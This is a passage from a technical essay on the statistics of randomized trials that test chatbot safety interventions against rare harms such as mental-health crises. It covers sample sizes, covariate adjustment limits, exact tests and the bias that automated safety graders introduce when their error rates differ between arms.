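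The real effect could be larger or smaller than a halving. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update cut undesirable replies by 65% in conversations about severe mental health symptoms and about suicide, and by about 80% in those showing emotional reliance. If harm to users also fell by 65%, a trial would need 12,500 users per arm. But some people who talk to a chatbot in a crisis would come to harm whatever it replied. If bad replies caused a fifth of the harms, cutting those replies by 65% would prevent only 13% of the harms, and the trial would need about 430,000 users per arm.

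### A limit on what covariates can explain

For the reliance score, covariates with an R² of 0.4 could save the developer thousands of users. With a rare yes-or-no outcome, R² cannot come anywhere near 0.4 unless some users have a very high risk. If *p* is the overall rate of harm and *m* is the highest risk that the regression assigns to anyone, then

R² ≤ (m − p)/(1 − p).

To prove this, let Yᵢ be 1 if user *i* is harmed and 0 otherwise, and let fᵢ be the risk that a least-squares regression with an intercept assigns to that user.

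1. The residuals Yᵢ − fᵢ average zero, so the fitted risks average p.
2. The residuals are also uncorrelated with the fitted risks, so Σ(Yᵢ − fᵢ)fᵢ = 0, and therefore (1/n)Σfᵢ² = (1/n)ΣYᵢfᵢ.
3. On the right-hand side, unharmed users contribute nothing and harmed users contribute at most m each. Since a share p of users are harmed, the right-hand side is at most mp.
4. The variance of the fitted risks, (1/n)Σfᵢ² − p², is therefore at most mp − p² = p(m − p).
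5. The variance of the outcome is p(1 − p). R² is the first variance divided by the second, which gives the bound.

Replacing m in step 3 with the average fitted risk among the users who were harmed turns the bound into an exact formula. To reach an R² of 0.4, the average risk predicted in advance from those users' covariates would have to be about 40%. A developer that could identify such people should probably be helping them already without waiting for the result of a trial.

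Suppose that 1% of users carry a risk of 6%, and that the overall rate is still 2 in 1,000. The other 99% then have a risk of about 1.4 in 1,000, so the high-risk users are more than 40 times as likely to be harmed. Few predictors are that strong. Yet these users account for only 30% of the harms, and the average fitted risk among harmed users is

0.3 × 0.06 + 0.7 × 0.0014 ≈ 0.019.

R² is then (0.019 − 0.002)/0.998, or about 1.7%, and adjustment shortens the confidence interval by less than 1%. Even if every harm occurred among users with a 6% risk, R² would be only 5.8% and the interval would shrink by 3%.

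The bound is always smaller than m, so a developer can use m as a looser bound without knowing the overall rate. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the highest share of any subject area. The share was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development. Subject area alone therefore explains less than 8% of the variance in whether a conversation has this potential. It would explain even less of the variance in actual harm, which is much rarer in every area.

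The limit applies to machine learning too, because the proof works for any well-calibrated prediction, meaning that 6% of the people with a predicted risk of 6% are harmed. A more flexible model helps only if it finds people whose true risk is higher. A regression on 300 covariates may assign very high risks to the few harmed users in its own data, but these predictions come from overfitting and would not hold for new users.

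The same bound applies to experiments on prompts, with each prompt's probability of a harmful reply replacing the fitted risk. If no prompt gets a harmful reply more than 6% of the time, the correlation between two replies to the same prompt is below 0.06, and running every prompt through both versions reduces the variance by less than 6%. The correlation of 0.7 in the earlier example was possible only because some prompts got a harmful reply nearly every time. Such prompts may well exist, and a developer can find them by running the model on each prompt many times, but it can't measure a user's risk this way.

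### Balancing and adjusting with eight cases

Of the 4,000 users in the example, 40 would be at high risk. A random split might put 23 of them in the treated arm and 17 in the control arm. We would expect that split to give the treated arm about a third of a case more than the control arm. But chance alone typically makes the case counts differ by about three. Rerandomization could remove the third of a case but would leave nearly all of the remaining difference.

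By the formula for rerandomization, a strict rule that balances the high-risk users perfectly reduces the variance by 1.7%, which is equivalent to adding about 70 users to the 4,000. Adjustment has the same limit, and the Lasso would probably fall short of it. Each arm has about 20 high-risk users, and there is a 29% chance that none of those in the control arm will be harmed. In that case, the data from that arm would give no basis for selecting the covariate. If the developer also records 100 unrelated facts that are each true of 1% of users, about four of them will be true of at least one of the four harmed users in an arm, and will look like risk factors.

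A risk score based on users outside the trial would avoid this selection problem, but the bound on R² applies to it too.

A trial with a million users can detect a cut of about 12% in the harm, with or without adjustment for the high-risk group. Detecting a 10% cut would take about 744,000 users per arm without adjustment and 731,000 with it. A company with hundreds of millions of users can usually add the extra 13,000 per arm more easily than it can build and defend a statistical adjustment. Covariate adjustment therefore can't make up for a small sample when the harm is rare, and it is hardly needed once the trial is large enough to detect the effect.

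A developer can balance its arms to estimate the effect on the reliance score more precisely without making the harm estimate less precise, but it should not report that balance as evidence that the harm estimate is precise.

### Enrolling high-risk users

Adjusting for this covariate shortens the interval by less than 1%, but the developer can gain much more by using it to choose whom to enrol, which trialists call enrichment. If the trial enrols only users with a 6% risk, it needs about 750 people per arm to detect a halving of that risk, a thirtieth of the number needed among all users.

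A compromise is to enrol users at every risk level but over-represent the high-risk ones, then weight each group in the estimate by its true share of the population. With the numbers above, high-risk users should make up about 6% of the trial, compared with 1% of the population. The table assumes that the intervention halves every user's risk.

| Trial | Users per arm | Expected cases (control, treated) | Accounts needed to find enough high-risk users |
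|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 23,500 | 47, 24 | None beyond the trial |
| All users, 6% at high risk, reweighted | 18,500 | 91, 45 | 220,000 |
| High-risk users only | 750 | 45, 22 | 150,000 |

Reweighting reduces the required size by about a fifth, which is over ten times the reduction from adjustment. The estimate still describes all users. Williams and colleagues suggest the same approach for very rare failures in simulated conversations. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of a million, so the developer would sample more of the conversations likely to produce it and then correct for the bias.

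A trial confined to high-risk users exposes far fewer people to an untested intervention than a trial of all users, but about as many people in the control arm are harmed, because the same precision requires about the same number of cases. These harms are easier to justify if the control arm receives the current product with all its existing protections, and if the developer monitors the trial and can stop it early.

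Enrichment still works if the risk score overestimates risk. Users whom a developer selects during a bad week may recover on their own, so their risk in the following months may be 3% instead of 6%. The trial would then need about 1,530 users per arm, still a fifteenth of the number for a trial of all users. The other methods are also somewhat more useful in a trial of a few thousand high-risk users. Suppose a quarter of them have a 15% risk and the rest 3%. R² is then about 5%, which gives a modest gain but is almost three times the R² among all users.

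Finding these users is the harder part. Sharma and colleagues saw signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300, and evidence of actual harm was more common when users were more vulnerable, more attached to the chatbot or more inclined to treat it as an authority. But they rated vulnerability and harm in the same conversation, whereas a developer has to select users by what they wrote before the trial. Nobody has shown how well that predicts later harm. Medical history may not be enough either. At the medical center Dolan describes, requiring an earlier episode of psychosis would have excluded 61% of the patients.

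An enriched trial estimates the effect only for the kind of people it enrolled. In the example, the intervention lowers the risk of high-risk users by 3 percentage points. Averaged over all users, the reduction would be 0.1 points if the intervention halved everyone's risk, and 0.03 points if it helped only high-risk users. If it helped only high-risk users, it would prevent 15% of all harms, because 70% of harms happen to other users.

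The intervention might also harm users who don't meet the trial's entry rule. A banner that helps someone in a crisis could frighten or annoy someone who is only sad, and discourage them from seeking help. If the intervention raised the risk of these other 99% of users by about 21%, that would cancel the benefit, and the developer would need about 270,000 of them per arm to detect the increase. A developer with good evidence from an enriched trial could therefore restrict the intervention to users who meet the same entry rule. Giving it to everyone would require a separate argument that other users will not be worse off.

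## Confidence intervals and tests when few harms occur

The theorems on rerandomization and Lasso adjustment give confidence intervals based on a normal approximation, sometimes combined with a truncated normal variable. With eight cases of harm among 4,000 users, this approximation is poor and there is almost no information for fitting the Lasso. Some older methods count the possible treatment assignments instead, so they do not need a large sample and remain valid with eight cases. Even with these methods, however, eight cases provide little information about the intervention's effect.

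### Cases matter, not users

The theorems describe a sequence of increasingly large trials in which the variance of the outcome converges to a fixed value. Lu and Ding, for example, require the variance that the covariates leave unexplained to converge to a value above zero. A harm with rate *p* has variance p(1 − p), or about 0.002 if it affects 2 in 1,000 users.

If the developer's trial grew to a million users and the rate stayed at 2 in 1,000, there would be 2,000 cases and the theorems would apply. But if the number of cases stayed at eight as the trial grew, the rate and the variance would shrink towards zero and the conditions would fail. The second scenario is the better guide to the developer's actual trial because it keeps the number of cases small, which is what makes the analysis difficult. Rescaling the outcome to a variance of 1 does not help, because its fourth moment would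 then grow with the trial, which violates one of the conditions for the Lasso.

Li and Ding (2016), in *General forms of finite population central limit theorems*, give a condition for a sample mean to be approximately normal. With two arms of equal size, the following ratio must be close to zero:

(largest squared deviation from the mean) / (users per arm × variance).

For a rare harm, the ratio's numerator is the squared deviation of a harmed user, which is almost 1, and its denominator is about half the total number of cases. The ratio is therefore about 2 divided by the number of cases. With eight cases it is 0.25, whether the trial has 4,000 users or 4 million. For a normally distributed reliance score in the 4,000-user trial, it would be about 0.006. Li and Ding add that the number of cases in one arm approaches a normal distribution only if its variance grows without limit. With eight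 cases this variance is about 2, however many users the developer enrols.

The table shows how this affects a test with eight cases. The exact p-value is calculated by assuming that the intervention had no effect, so each case was equally likely to fall in either arm.

| Split of the eight cases | p-value from the normal approximation | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 8–0 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| 7–1 | 0.034 | 0.070 |
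| 6–2 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 5–3 | 0.48 | 0.73 |

A 7–1 split is significant at the 5% level by the normal test, although chance alone produces a split at least that uneven in 7% of trials with eight cases. With 70 cases, roughly the number needed to detect a halving of the risk, the normal and exact tests nearly agree. Their p-values for a 44–26 split are 0.03 and 0.04, respectively.

The exact test makes it even harder to detect a real effect in a small trial. With five cases or fewer, no result can be significant, because even a 5–0 split has a p-value of 0.06. If the intervention halves the risk, a trial with 2,000 users per arm has about a 5% chance of a significant result, rather than the 13% calculated with the normal approximation.

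### The Lasso with four cases in an arm

Suppose each arm has four harmed users, and the analyst must rely on them when using the Lasso to select which of the 300 covariates predict harm. If the analyst chooses the penalty by cross-validation with ten groups of users, at least six groups contain no harmed user. In those groups, the model that predicts the lowest risk fits best, so they provide no evidence that any covariate predicts harm.

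Suppose a covariate is true of 20 users in the arm, one of whom was harmed. The observed risk is 5% for these users and 0.15% for everyone else. The covariate's correlation with the harm is 0.11, about five times the typical correlation of an unrelated covariate, so the lasso would select it at the penalty of 0.07 from the reliance score example. The association could be due to chance, but one case among 20 users is also the most likely result if their risk really is 6%. No penalty can keep a real risk factor and drop a chance association when both have the same correlation with the harm.

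Cross-validation drops a covariate that applies to only one harmed user in the arm, whether it is a real risk factor or a coincidence. When the analyst leaves out the group that contains the harmed user, the remaining data give no sign that the covariate matters. When the analyst leaves out another group, the model predicts too high a risk for the unharmed users the covariate applies to. A covariate therefore needs to apply to at least two harmed users in the arm to be selected. Among 20 users with a 6% risk, at least two are harmed only about a third of the time, so the Lasso will usually miss even this strong risk factor. It can still select coincidental covariates if they are common. Out of 100 unrelated covariates that each apply to a tenth of users, about five will apply to at least two of the four harmed users.

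If the Lasso selects no covariates, the adjustment leaves the difference in means unchanged. Selecting a covariate that applies to very few users can distort the estimate. Suppose a conversation topic appears in the history of only one user, who is in the treated arm and comes to harm. If the Lasso selects the topic and the analyst refits the model by ordinary regression, the regression attributes that harm entirely to the topic. The adjustment then removes half a case from the treated arm, which moves the estimate by 0.00025, a quarter of the true effect of an intervention that halves the risk. If every harmed user had such a topic, the regression would attribute every harm to the topics, the estimated effect would shrink by half and the estimated variance would be zero.

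Excluding very rare covariates, as Bloniarz and colleagues did with the PAC-man data, would prevent this. Adjusting only for a risk score fitted to users outside the trial would also prevent it.

### When an arm has no cases

If an arm has no cases, every outcome in it is zero, so it adds nothing to the unadjusted variance estimate that Zhu and colleagues use. If neither arm has any cases, the estimated effect is zero and the 95% confidence interval runs from zero to zero.

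The error is easier to overlook when only one arm has no cases. With four cases in the control arm and none in the treated arm, the estimated effect is a fall of 0.2 percentage points, with an interval from a fall of 0.004 points to a fall of 0.396 points. The interval excludes zero only because the formula treats the risk in the treated arm as if it were known to be zero. The exact p-value for a 4–0 split is 0.125.

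A short calculation shows how high the risk could still be. If each user has a risk of *p*, independently of the others, the chance of no cases among *n* users is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the upper 95% confidence limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If none of n treated users comes to harm, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of harm is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 2,000 treated users, that limit is 0.15%, which would be about 1.35 million people among ChatGPT's weekly users. In the Woebot trial, none of the 81 users of the generative version had a serious adverse event, so the limit is 3.7%. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, a developer would need 30,000 treated users with no harm.

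The rule treats the users as random draws from a wider population. The design-based version instead limits how many of the 4,000 users in the trial would be harmed if all of them had the intervention. If there were five such users, the chance that all five landed in the control arm, where nobody would notice them, would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. With four it would be about 6%, so the upper limit is four of the 4,000 users, or 0.1%. This limit is lower than 0.15% because the developer has already seen half of these users unharmed, but it does not apply to anyone outside the trial.

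### Separation in logistic regression

Analysts often prefer logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes because it keeps every predicted risk between 0 and 1. With one covariate *x*, the model is

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + bx.

Suppose x is 1 for heavy users and 0 for light users, and all four harmed users in an arm are heavy users. The model fits best if the predicted risk for light users is exactly zero, which would require the coefficient b to be infinite. The software either reports an error or stops at some very large number. This problem, called separation, arises when all users with certain covariate values have the same outcome. If a yes-or-no covariate is true of half of all users and unrelated to harm, there is a one in eight chance that it is true of all four harmed users or of none. Among 300 such covariates, about 37 would cause separation by chance. The treatment variable also causes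 separation if an arm has no harmed users.

In *Leveraging baseline covariates to analyze small cluster-randomized trials*, Angela Zhu, Mitra and colleagues (2022) used simulations to measure how often logistic regression fails in trials that randomize whole groups of people, as a developer might randomize client companies. The trials had 6 to 30 groups, with an average of 30 or 100 people each. The outcome affected about 10% of people in the control arm and 5% in the treated arm in some simulations, and about 5% and 2.5% in others.

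With six groups of 30 and the lower rates, a trial had about seven cases. The regression failed to produce an estimate in about a third of these simulated trials when it included six strongly predictive covariates, and in about 98% when it included 15. With ten groups and 15 covariates, it failed in about 80%.

Weighting failed much less often than regression. It uses the covariates to predict each person's arm instead of the outcome, and gives more weight to people whose characteristics are under-represented in their arm. Both arms contain many people, so the model has enough data even if the outcome is rare. Weighting made the estimates moderately more precise when the covariates were strong predictors of the outcome. When they were weak predictors, neither method helped much, and sometimes they made the estimates slightly less precise.

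The researchers also re-analysed a trial of a sedation protocol in 31 children's intensive care units. About 140 of the 2,449 children had noisy breathing after doctors removed their breathing tubes. Regression on 11 covariates raised the estimated variance of the log odds ratio by 20%, while the best form of weighting lowered it by 12%. The apparent increase in noisy breathing under the new protocol was statistically significant before adjustment but not after. Zhu, Mitra and colleagues leave open whether adjustment can improve precision for outcomes that affect fewer than 1% of people, but the bound on R² suggests that any gain would be small.

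### Penalties and overfitting

A penalty on the coefficients keeps them finite. The Firth correction, introduced in 1993, adds a penalty designed to remove most of the small-sample bias. In a model without covariates, it amounts to adding half a case and half a non-case to each arm, so an arm with no cases among 2,000 users has an estimated risk of 0.5/2,001, or 0.025%. A Bayesian alternative assumes that very large coefficients are unlikely, for example by giving the coefficients a Cauchy prior. Both methods always produce an estimate, but with so few cases the estimate depends heavily on the penalty or prior.

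Alene, Van Lancker and Vansteelandt (2026) tested both remedies in *On the use of G-computation in small randomized controlled trials*. In G-computation, the analyst fits a model, uses it to predict each person's risk with and without the treatment, and averages the differences. The penalties distort these predictions, so the researchers recalibrated them to match the observed rate in each arm. If an arm had no cases, recalibration would push its predicted risks back to zero.

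The simulated trials had 50 to 200 people, and in most of them the outcome was common. With 200 people and ten covariates, the 95% intervals covered the true effect in 93% to 96% of trials. With 80 covariates, coverage dropped to about 60% with either the Cauchy assumption or the Firth correction, and to 77% when a Lasso first selected the covariates. The models had overfitted, and cross-fitting raised the Lasso method's coverage to 92%.

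The rarest outcome in these simulations affected 6% of people in the treated arm and 15% in the control arm. In a trial of 124 people, that is about four treated cases and nine control cases. Adjusting for six covariates reduced coverage only slightly, but the estimates varied as much as the unadjusted ones with both the standard method and the Lasso. This outcome was still about 30 times as common in the treated arm as the developer's harm.

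The simulation used data from a trial of treatment for sleep apnoea. When Alene and colleagues analysed the trial's actual results for high blood pressure with 67 covariates, standard adjustment gave a confidence interval a third as long as the unadjusted one. The Lasso with cross-fitting gave one nearly as long as the unadjusted interval, so most of the apparent gain was probably overfitting. A developer who sees covariates greatly shorten the interval for a rare harm has reason to suspect overfitting too.

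### A test that stays valid

Fisher's randomization test does not need a large sample or a model of the outcome. If the intervention made no difference to any user, the same eight users would have come to harm under every assignment. As in the test Goldstein and colleagues describe, the p-value is the share of accepted assignments, including the actual one, that split these eight users at least as unevenly as the trial did.

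If eight users are harmed and the trial has no balance rule, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to distribute them between the arms, all equally likely apart from a tiny correction for the fixed size of the arms. Two of these put all eight users in the same arm, so an 8–0 split has a p-value of 2/256, or 0.008. Another 16 produce a 7–1 split, which therefore has a p-value of 18/256, or 0.07.

Balancing five covariates among 4,000 users hardly changes these numbers, because it has little influence on which arm eight particular people are assigned to. In a trial with 20 client companies, allowing only accepted assignments could change the result considerably.

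The test can also adjust for covariates and remain valid. Under the hypothesis that the intervention affected nobody, the outcomes do not depend on the assignment. The developer can therefore fit one Lasso to all 4,000 users, ignoring which arm each user was in, and compare the two arms' average residuals under each accepted assignment. A poor fit may weaken the test, but it cannot raise the rate of false positives. The developer can therefore combine rerandomization with Lasso adjustment even when there are few cases, although the possible gain in precision is small.

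Lu and Ding distinguish this "sharp" null hypothesis, which rules out an effect on any user, from the "weak" one that the average effect is zero. Rejecting the sharp hypothesis is evidence that the intervention changed the outcome for at least one user in the trial. It does not establish how large the average effect is, or what would happen to users outside the trial.

The average effect can be zero even when the sharp hypothesis is false. This happens if, for instance, a helpline banner would prevent harm to eight users and cause harm to eight others. The test is then conservative. The trial would still have about eight cases on average, but the difference between the arms would have half the variance that the test assumes, so very uneven splits would be rarer.

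### Exact intervals for the average effect

A developer usually wants to know how large the effect is, not just whether there is one. *Exact confidence intervals for the average causal effect on a binary outcome* (Li and Ding, 2015) describes a simple method for complete randomization, where each arm is a random sample of all the users in the trial. The number of users harmed in the treated arm therefore gives an exact interval for how many of the 4,000 would be harmed if everyone had the intervention, and the control arm gives one for how many would be harmed if nobody had it. If each interval has 97.5% confidence, the smallest and largest differences they allow form an interval for the true difference with at least 95% confidence.

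The table applies this method with standard limits for each arm. Li and Ding use an optimized version that can be slightly narrower.

| Cases (control, treated) | Estimated change in harms if all 4,000 had the intervention | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | 16 fewer | 28 fewer to 3 fewer |
| 7, 1 | 12 fewer | 25 fewer to 1 more |
| 4, 4 | None | 14 fewer to 14 more |
| 0, 0 | None | 6 fewer to 6 more |

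Unlike the randomization test, this interval is for the average effect and allows the intervention to help some users and harm others. Its width also stays above zero when there are no cases.

Another method, from Li and Ding, tests every pattern of individual effects that could have produced the data and keeps those it does not reject. Its intervals are often shorter in their examples, which have 16 to 24 people. *Fast Algorithms for Exact Confidence Intervals in Randomized Experiments with Binary Outcomes* (Zhang, 2026) speeds up this method for trials that assign users by coin flips or within matched pairs. With 4,000 users, Zhang's algorithm needs fewer than 100 tests.

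For a rare harm in a large trial, however, this second method gives far too wide an interval. With four cases in each arm of the developer's trial, the interval would run from about 60 fewer harms to 60 more, because the method cannot exclude some absurd possibilities. For example, the intervention might harm 1,000 users and protect 1,000 others, with almost all of the first group assigned by chance to the control arm and almost all of the second to the treated arm. The chance of this is practically zero, but the test uses only the difference between the arms, which is unremarkable in this scenario. The simpler method rules the scenario out because it uses the number of cases in each arm.

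After rerandomization, the simpler interval is no longer strictly exact, because the chance that a group of users splits between the arms in a given way depends on their covariates, and the developer does not know which users would have been harmed in the other arm. The error should be small for a handful of people among 4,000, unless some of them have extreme values on the balancing covariates. It could matter in a trial with few units, where only the test of the sharp hypothesis would remain exact.

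### Why a null result is not evidence of safety

Suppose the developer is testing a new model and finds four cases in each arm. The p-value is 1, so a press release might report "no significant increase in harm" even though the exact interval includes up to 14 additional harms among the 4,000 users, when only about eight would be expected without the new model. Even if the new model doubled the risk, the exact test would give a significant result in only about 13% of trials of this size.

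The test is poorly suited to a launch decision because it assumes the new model is harmless, and the less data the developer collects, the harder that assumption is to reject. A developer who wants evidence of safety should instead state, before the trial, the largest increase in harm that would be acceptable. The trial supports a launch only if the upper end of the confidence interval is below that limit.

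Showing that a new model does not raise the rate of a harm by more than an acceptable margin requires far more users. Suppose the harm affects 2 in 1,000 users and the developer would accept an increase to at most 3 in 1,000, a margin of 1 in 1,000. If the new model is no worse than the old one, a trial needs about 31,000 users per arm for an 80% chance of showing that the increase is below this margin. With 2,000 per arm, even a trial with no cases could not rule out six additional harms among the 4,000 users, or 1.5 in 1,000, which is above the margin.

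## Harms counted by automated graders, and substitute outcomes

A trial needs about 47,000 users to detect a halving of the harm, too many for people to read all their conversations. The developer would instead use a grader, a model that reads the conversations and labels each user as harmed or not. The calculations so far do not account for errors in these labels. When a harm is rare, most of the users labeled as harmed were not harmed, even if the grader is accurate, and a small difference in its error rates between the arms can outweigh the effect of the intervention.

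### Mostly false alarms

Suppose the grader catches 90% of harmed users (its sensitivity, Se) and clears 99% of unharmed ones (its specificity, Sp). If the true rate of harm is *p*, the share of users it flags is

p̃ = Se · p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p).

For a harm that affects 2 in 1,000 users, this gives a flag rate of 0.0018 + 0.0100, or about 1.2%, which is six times the true rate of harm. Only 15% of the flags are correct. Among the 4,000 users in the example, the grader would flag about 47, of whom seven would have been harmed.

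If the grader is equally accurate in both arms, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.89 here. This shrinkage is mild, but the false flags also increase the variance of the outcome almost sixfold, from 0.0020 to 0.0116. To detect a halving of the harm, the developer would need about 222,000 users per arm instead of 23,500.

The 99% has to be the share of unharmed users the grader clears, rather than the share of harmless conversations. If a grader cleared 99% of harmless conversations and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 63% of unharmed users at least once over 100 conversations each.

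### When the intervention changes the grader's errors

A safeguard usually changes the model's writing, which is what the grader evaluates. Suppose a new model responds more warmly to people in distress, and the grader sometimes misclassifies this warmth as encouraging dependence, so it clears 98.8% of unharmed users in the treated arm and 99% in the control arm. The false positive rates then differ by 0.2 percentage points, which is as large as the whole harm rate. Even if the new model prevented every harm, the grader would flag 1.20% of treated users and 1.18% of control users, making the new model look slightly worse than the old one.

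Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general formula. The grader's net error in an arm is

b = (1 − Sp)(1 − p) − (1 − Se)p,

or false flags minus missed harms, as a share of all users. The measured effect differs from the true one by the treated arm's b minus the control arm's. A single accuracy figure for both arms together does not reveal this difference.

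Randomization makes the users in the two arms comparable, but it does not remove the bias from grading errors, which arise after assignment from text that the intervention has changed. Rerandomization and Lasso adjustment do not remove it either, because they correct only for imbalance in user characteristics fixed before assignment.

A larger trial makes the problem worse. With 2,000 users per arm, the false difference is about half a standard error, too small to distinguish from noise. With 500,000 per arm, it is about nine standard errors, so the developer would almost certainly announce an effect that does not exist. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which studies treatments labelled by language models, also warns that the bias remains in very large samples even as the standard error approaches zero.

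The Lasso can make such an estimate look more trustworthy. Suppose 2% of users write crime fiction with the chatbot, and the grader wrongly flags 30% of them. These users would account for about half of all flags, and whether a user writes crime fiction would explain about 15% of the variance in flags. The strong risk factor in the earlier example explained 1.7% of the variance in the harm itself. The Lasso would easily select the crime-fiction covariate, even though it predicts the grader's errors rather than harm, and the adjustment would shorten the confidence interval by about 8%. If the grader errs equally in both arms, this is a real gain, because the adjustment removes some of the noise from false flags. If it errs more in one arm, the adjustment narrows the interval around the wrong value.

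### How accurate safety graders are

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, give an example of errors that differ between conditions. They tested AI office assistants on the same emails with and without a memory of earlier correspondence. They used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to flag unsafe replies, such as those that leaked private information, and compared its labels with human labels for 855 pairs of replies. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a safeguard for models that take audio input, reports a similar check of 500 replies.

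| Replies | Safe replies wrongly flagged | Unsafe replies missed |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Tawaha and colleagues, without memory | 35 of 772 (4.5%) | 4 of 83 (4.8%) |
| Al-Tawaha and colleagues, with memory | 112 of 678 (16.5%) | 2 of 177 (1.1%) |
| *SARSteer* | 43 of 314 (13.7%) | 3 of 186 (1.6%) |

Memory raised the share of unsafe replies by 11 percentage points according to the human labels and by 20 points according to the grader's. The grader wrongly flagged some replies as leaks because they gave a student's own records back to that student. It flagged others for revealing details about people the replies never mentioned. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these mistakes do not depend on how much memory has built up, so the rise in violations as memory grows is still real. Their argument supports the trend, but not the size of the gap between having memory and having none.

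The grader in the *SARSteer* check reacted to surface cues about a reply's topic. The paper concludes that its safeguard probably works even better than measured, because the grader overstates risk. This conclusion follows only if the grader overstates risk about equally with and without the safeguard.

Crayton's own experiment asked six models about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, and varied how hard the follow-up message pressed for an answer. In a balanced sample of 288 answers, the grader had an F1 score (a common measure of accuracy) of 0.916. Its false-flag rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across the six kinds of message, though with so few answers chance could explain the range. A separate check of 300 matched cases was more conclusive. Under the grader's labels, expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points. Under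 a more careful rating, the increase was only 2.3 points and was not significant. That rating also came from a language model, so the true figure may differ from both.

Graders' accuracy also depends on the type of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that graders are better at recognizing explicit harms such as violence than at recognizing unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. The harms of most interest in a chatbot trial, such as reinforcing a delusion, are probably more like unsafe advice.

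These error rates do not carry over directly to a trial on users, because between 10% and 37% of the replies in the table were unsafe, far more than in ordinary use. A grader may almost never wrongly flag routine requests for code or recipes, so its false-flag rate on live traffic could be well below 1%. But if that rate were 4.5%, only about 4% of the flags would be correct for a harm that occurs at a rate of 2 in 1,000.

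### Correcting for known error rates

If the developer knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, it can solve the formula for the flagged share to get the true rate:

p = (p̃ + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to graders. In the example, (0.0118 − 0.01)/0.89 recovers the rate of 0.002. When both arms have the same error rates, the correction divides the measured effect and its standard error by 0.89. This corrects the size of the estimate but does not make it more precise, and the p-value does not change.

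The correction needs a very accurate figure for specificity. If the developer assumes 99% and the truth is 98.8%, the corrected harm rate is 0.42%, more than twice the real one. If the truth is 99.2%, the corrected rate is slightly below zero. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for one catalog fell below zero because that catalog's specificity was estimated from three labels. To estimate a specificity of 99% to within 0.1 points, people would have to check about 38,000 unharmed users, and an error of that size is still half the harm rate.

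Because the intervention can change the grader's error rates, the developer needs to estimate them separately for each arm. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which sharing error rates made a comparison worse. On biology questions from a knowledge test, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a grader's raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The grader barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, and the correction multiplied the resulting error.

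Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. Crayton's correction for each kind of message also gave a wide interval, from −15 to +20 points for one difference, with 48 labels for each kind.

### Combining the grader with human labels

Mozer and Miratrix (2023), in *More power to you*, offer a method that never needs the error rates. They developed it for education trials with thousands of student essays, where people can score only some of them. In each arm, people label a random sample, and the estimated rate is

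(average grader label, everyone in the arm) + (average of human label minus grader label, users people checked).

This is the prediction-powered inference described earlier for prompts, applied to each arm of a trial. The estimated effect is the difference between the arms' estimated rates. Because each arm has its own correction, the estimate is unbiased even if the grader's errors differ between the arms, provided the human labels are right.

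Its variance has two parts. One is Neyman's variance, which would remain if people labelled everyone. The other comes from labelling only a sample, and depends on how much the human and grader labels disagree. If people label a share *h* of each arm, the variance relative to using the human labels alone is

1 − R²(1 − h).

Here R² is 1 minus the ratio of the disagreement's variance to the true outcome's variance. It is usually positive for essay scores. For the rare harm, the variance of the disagreement is about 0.0101 and that of the outcome is only 0.0020, so R² is about −4. Adding the grader's labels would make the variance of the estimate about five times as large as it would be without them.

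The weight λ that *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* puts on the grader's labels prevents this. A formula in Fiedler's paper gives a best weight of about 0.15 here. Even with that weight, the grader reduces the variance due to sampling by only 14%, because few of its flags are right.

### Which conversations people should read

The grader is much more useful for deciding whom to check. In *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026) divide each arm into groups after the trial, sample each group at its own rate and weight the results by group size. The groups can depend on the grader's labels and differ between arms without biasing the estimate.

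Suppose each arm has 100,000 users, of whom 200 are harmed. The grader flags 1,178 users, including 180 of the harmed, and misses the other 20. To get the most precision from a fixed number of labels, the developer should use Neyman's allocation rule, which samples each group in proportion to its size times the standard deviation within it. With 3,000 labels per arm, people would check about 700 of the flagged users and 2,300 of the unflagged ones. Checking a flagged user is more informative, and people would check well over half of them, but the 20 missed harms contribute more to the total uncertainty because the unflagged group is so large.

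The table assumes the intervention has no effect. In its fourth row, the grader also marks 5,000 users as borderline, and 15 of the 20 missed harms occurred among these users.

| Whom people check in each arm | Harms found per arm | Standard error of the effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 at random | 6 | 0.115 |
| 3,000 at random, plus the grader's labels with the best weight | 6 | 0.107 |
| 700 flagged and 2,300 unflagged | 107 | 0.048 |
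| 3,000 from flagged, borderline and other users | 142 | 0.036 |
| All 100,000 | 200 | 0.020 |

An intervention that halves the harm lowers it by 0.1 points. That effect would be smaller than one standard error with random sampling, but is about twice the standard error with sampling by flag. Rerandomization could barely reduce the standard error here, because it affects only Neyman's part of the variance, which is about a sixth of the total in the third row, and the covariates explain little of that part.

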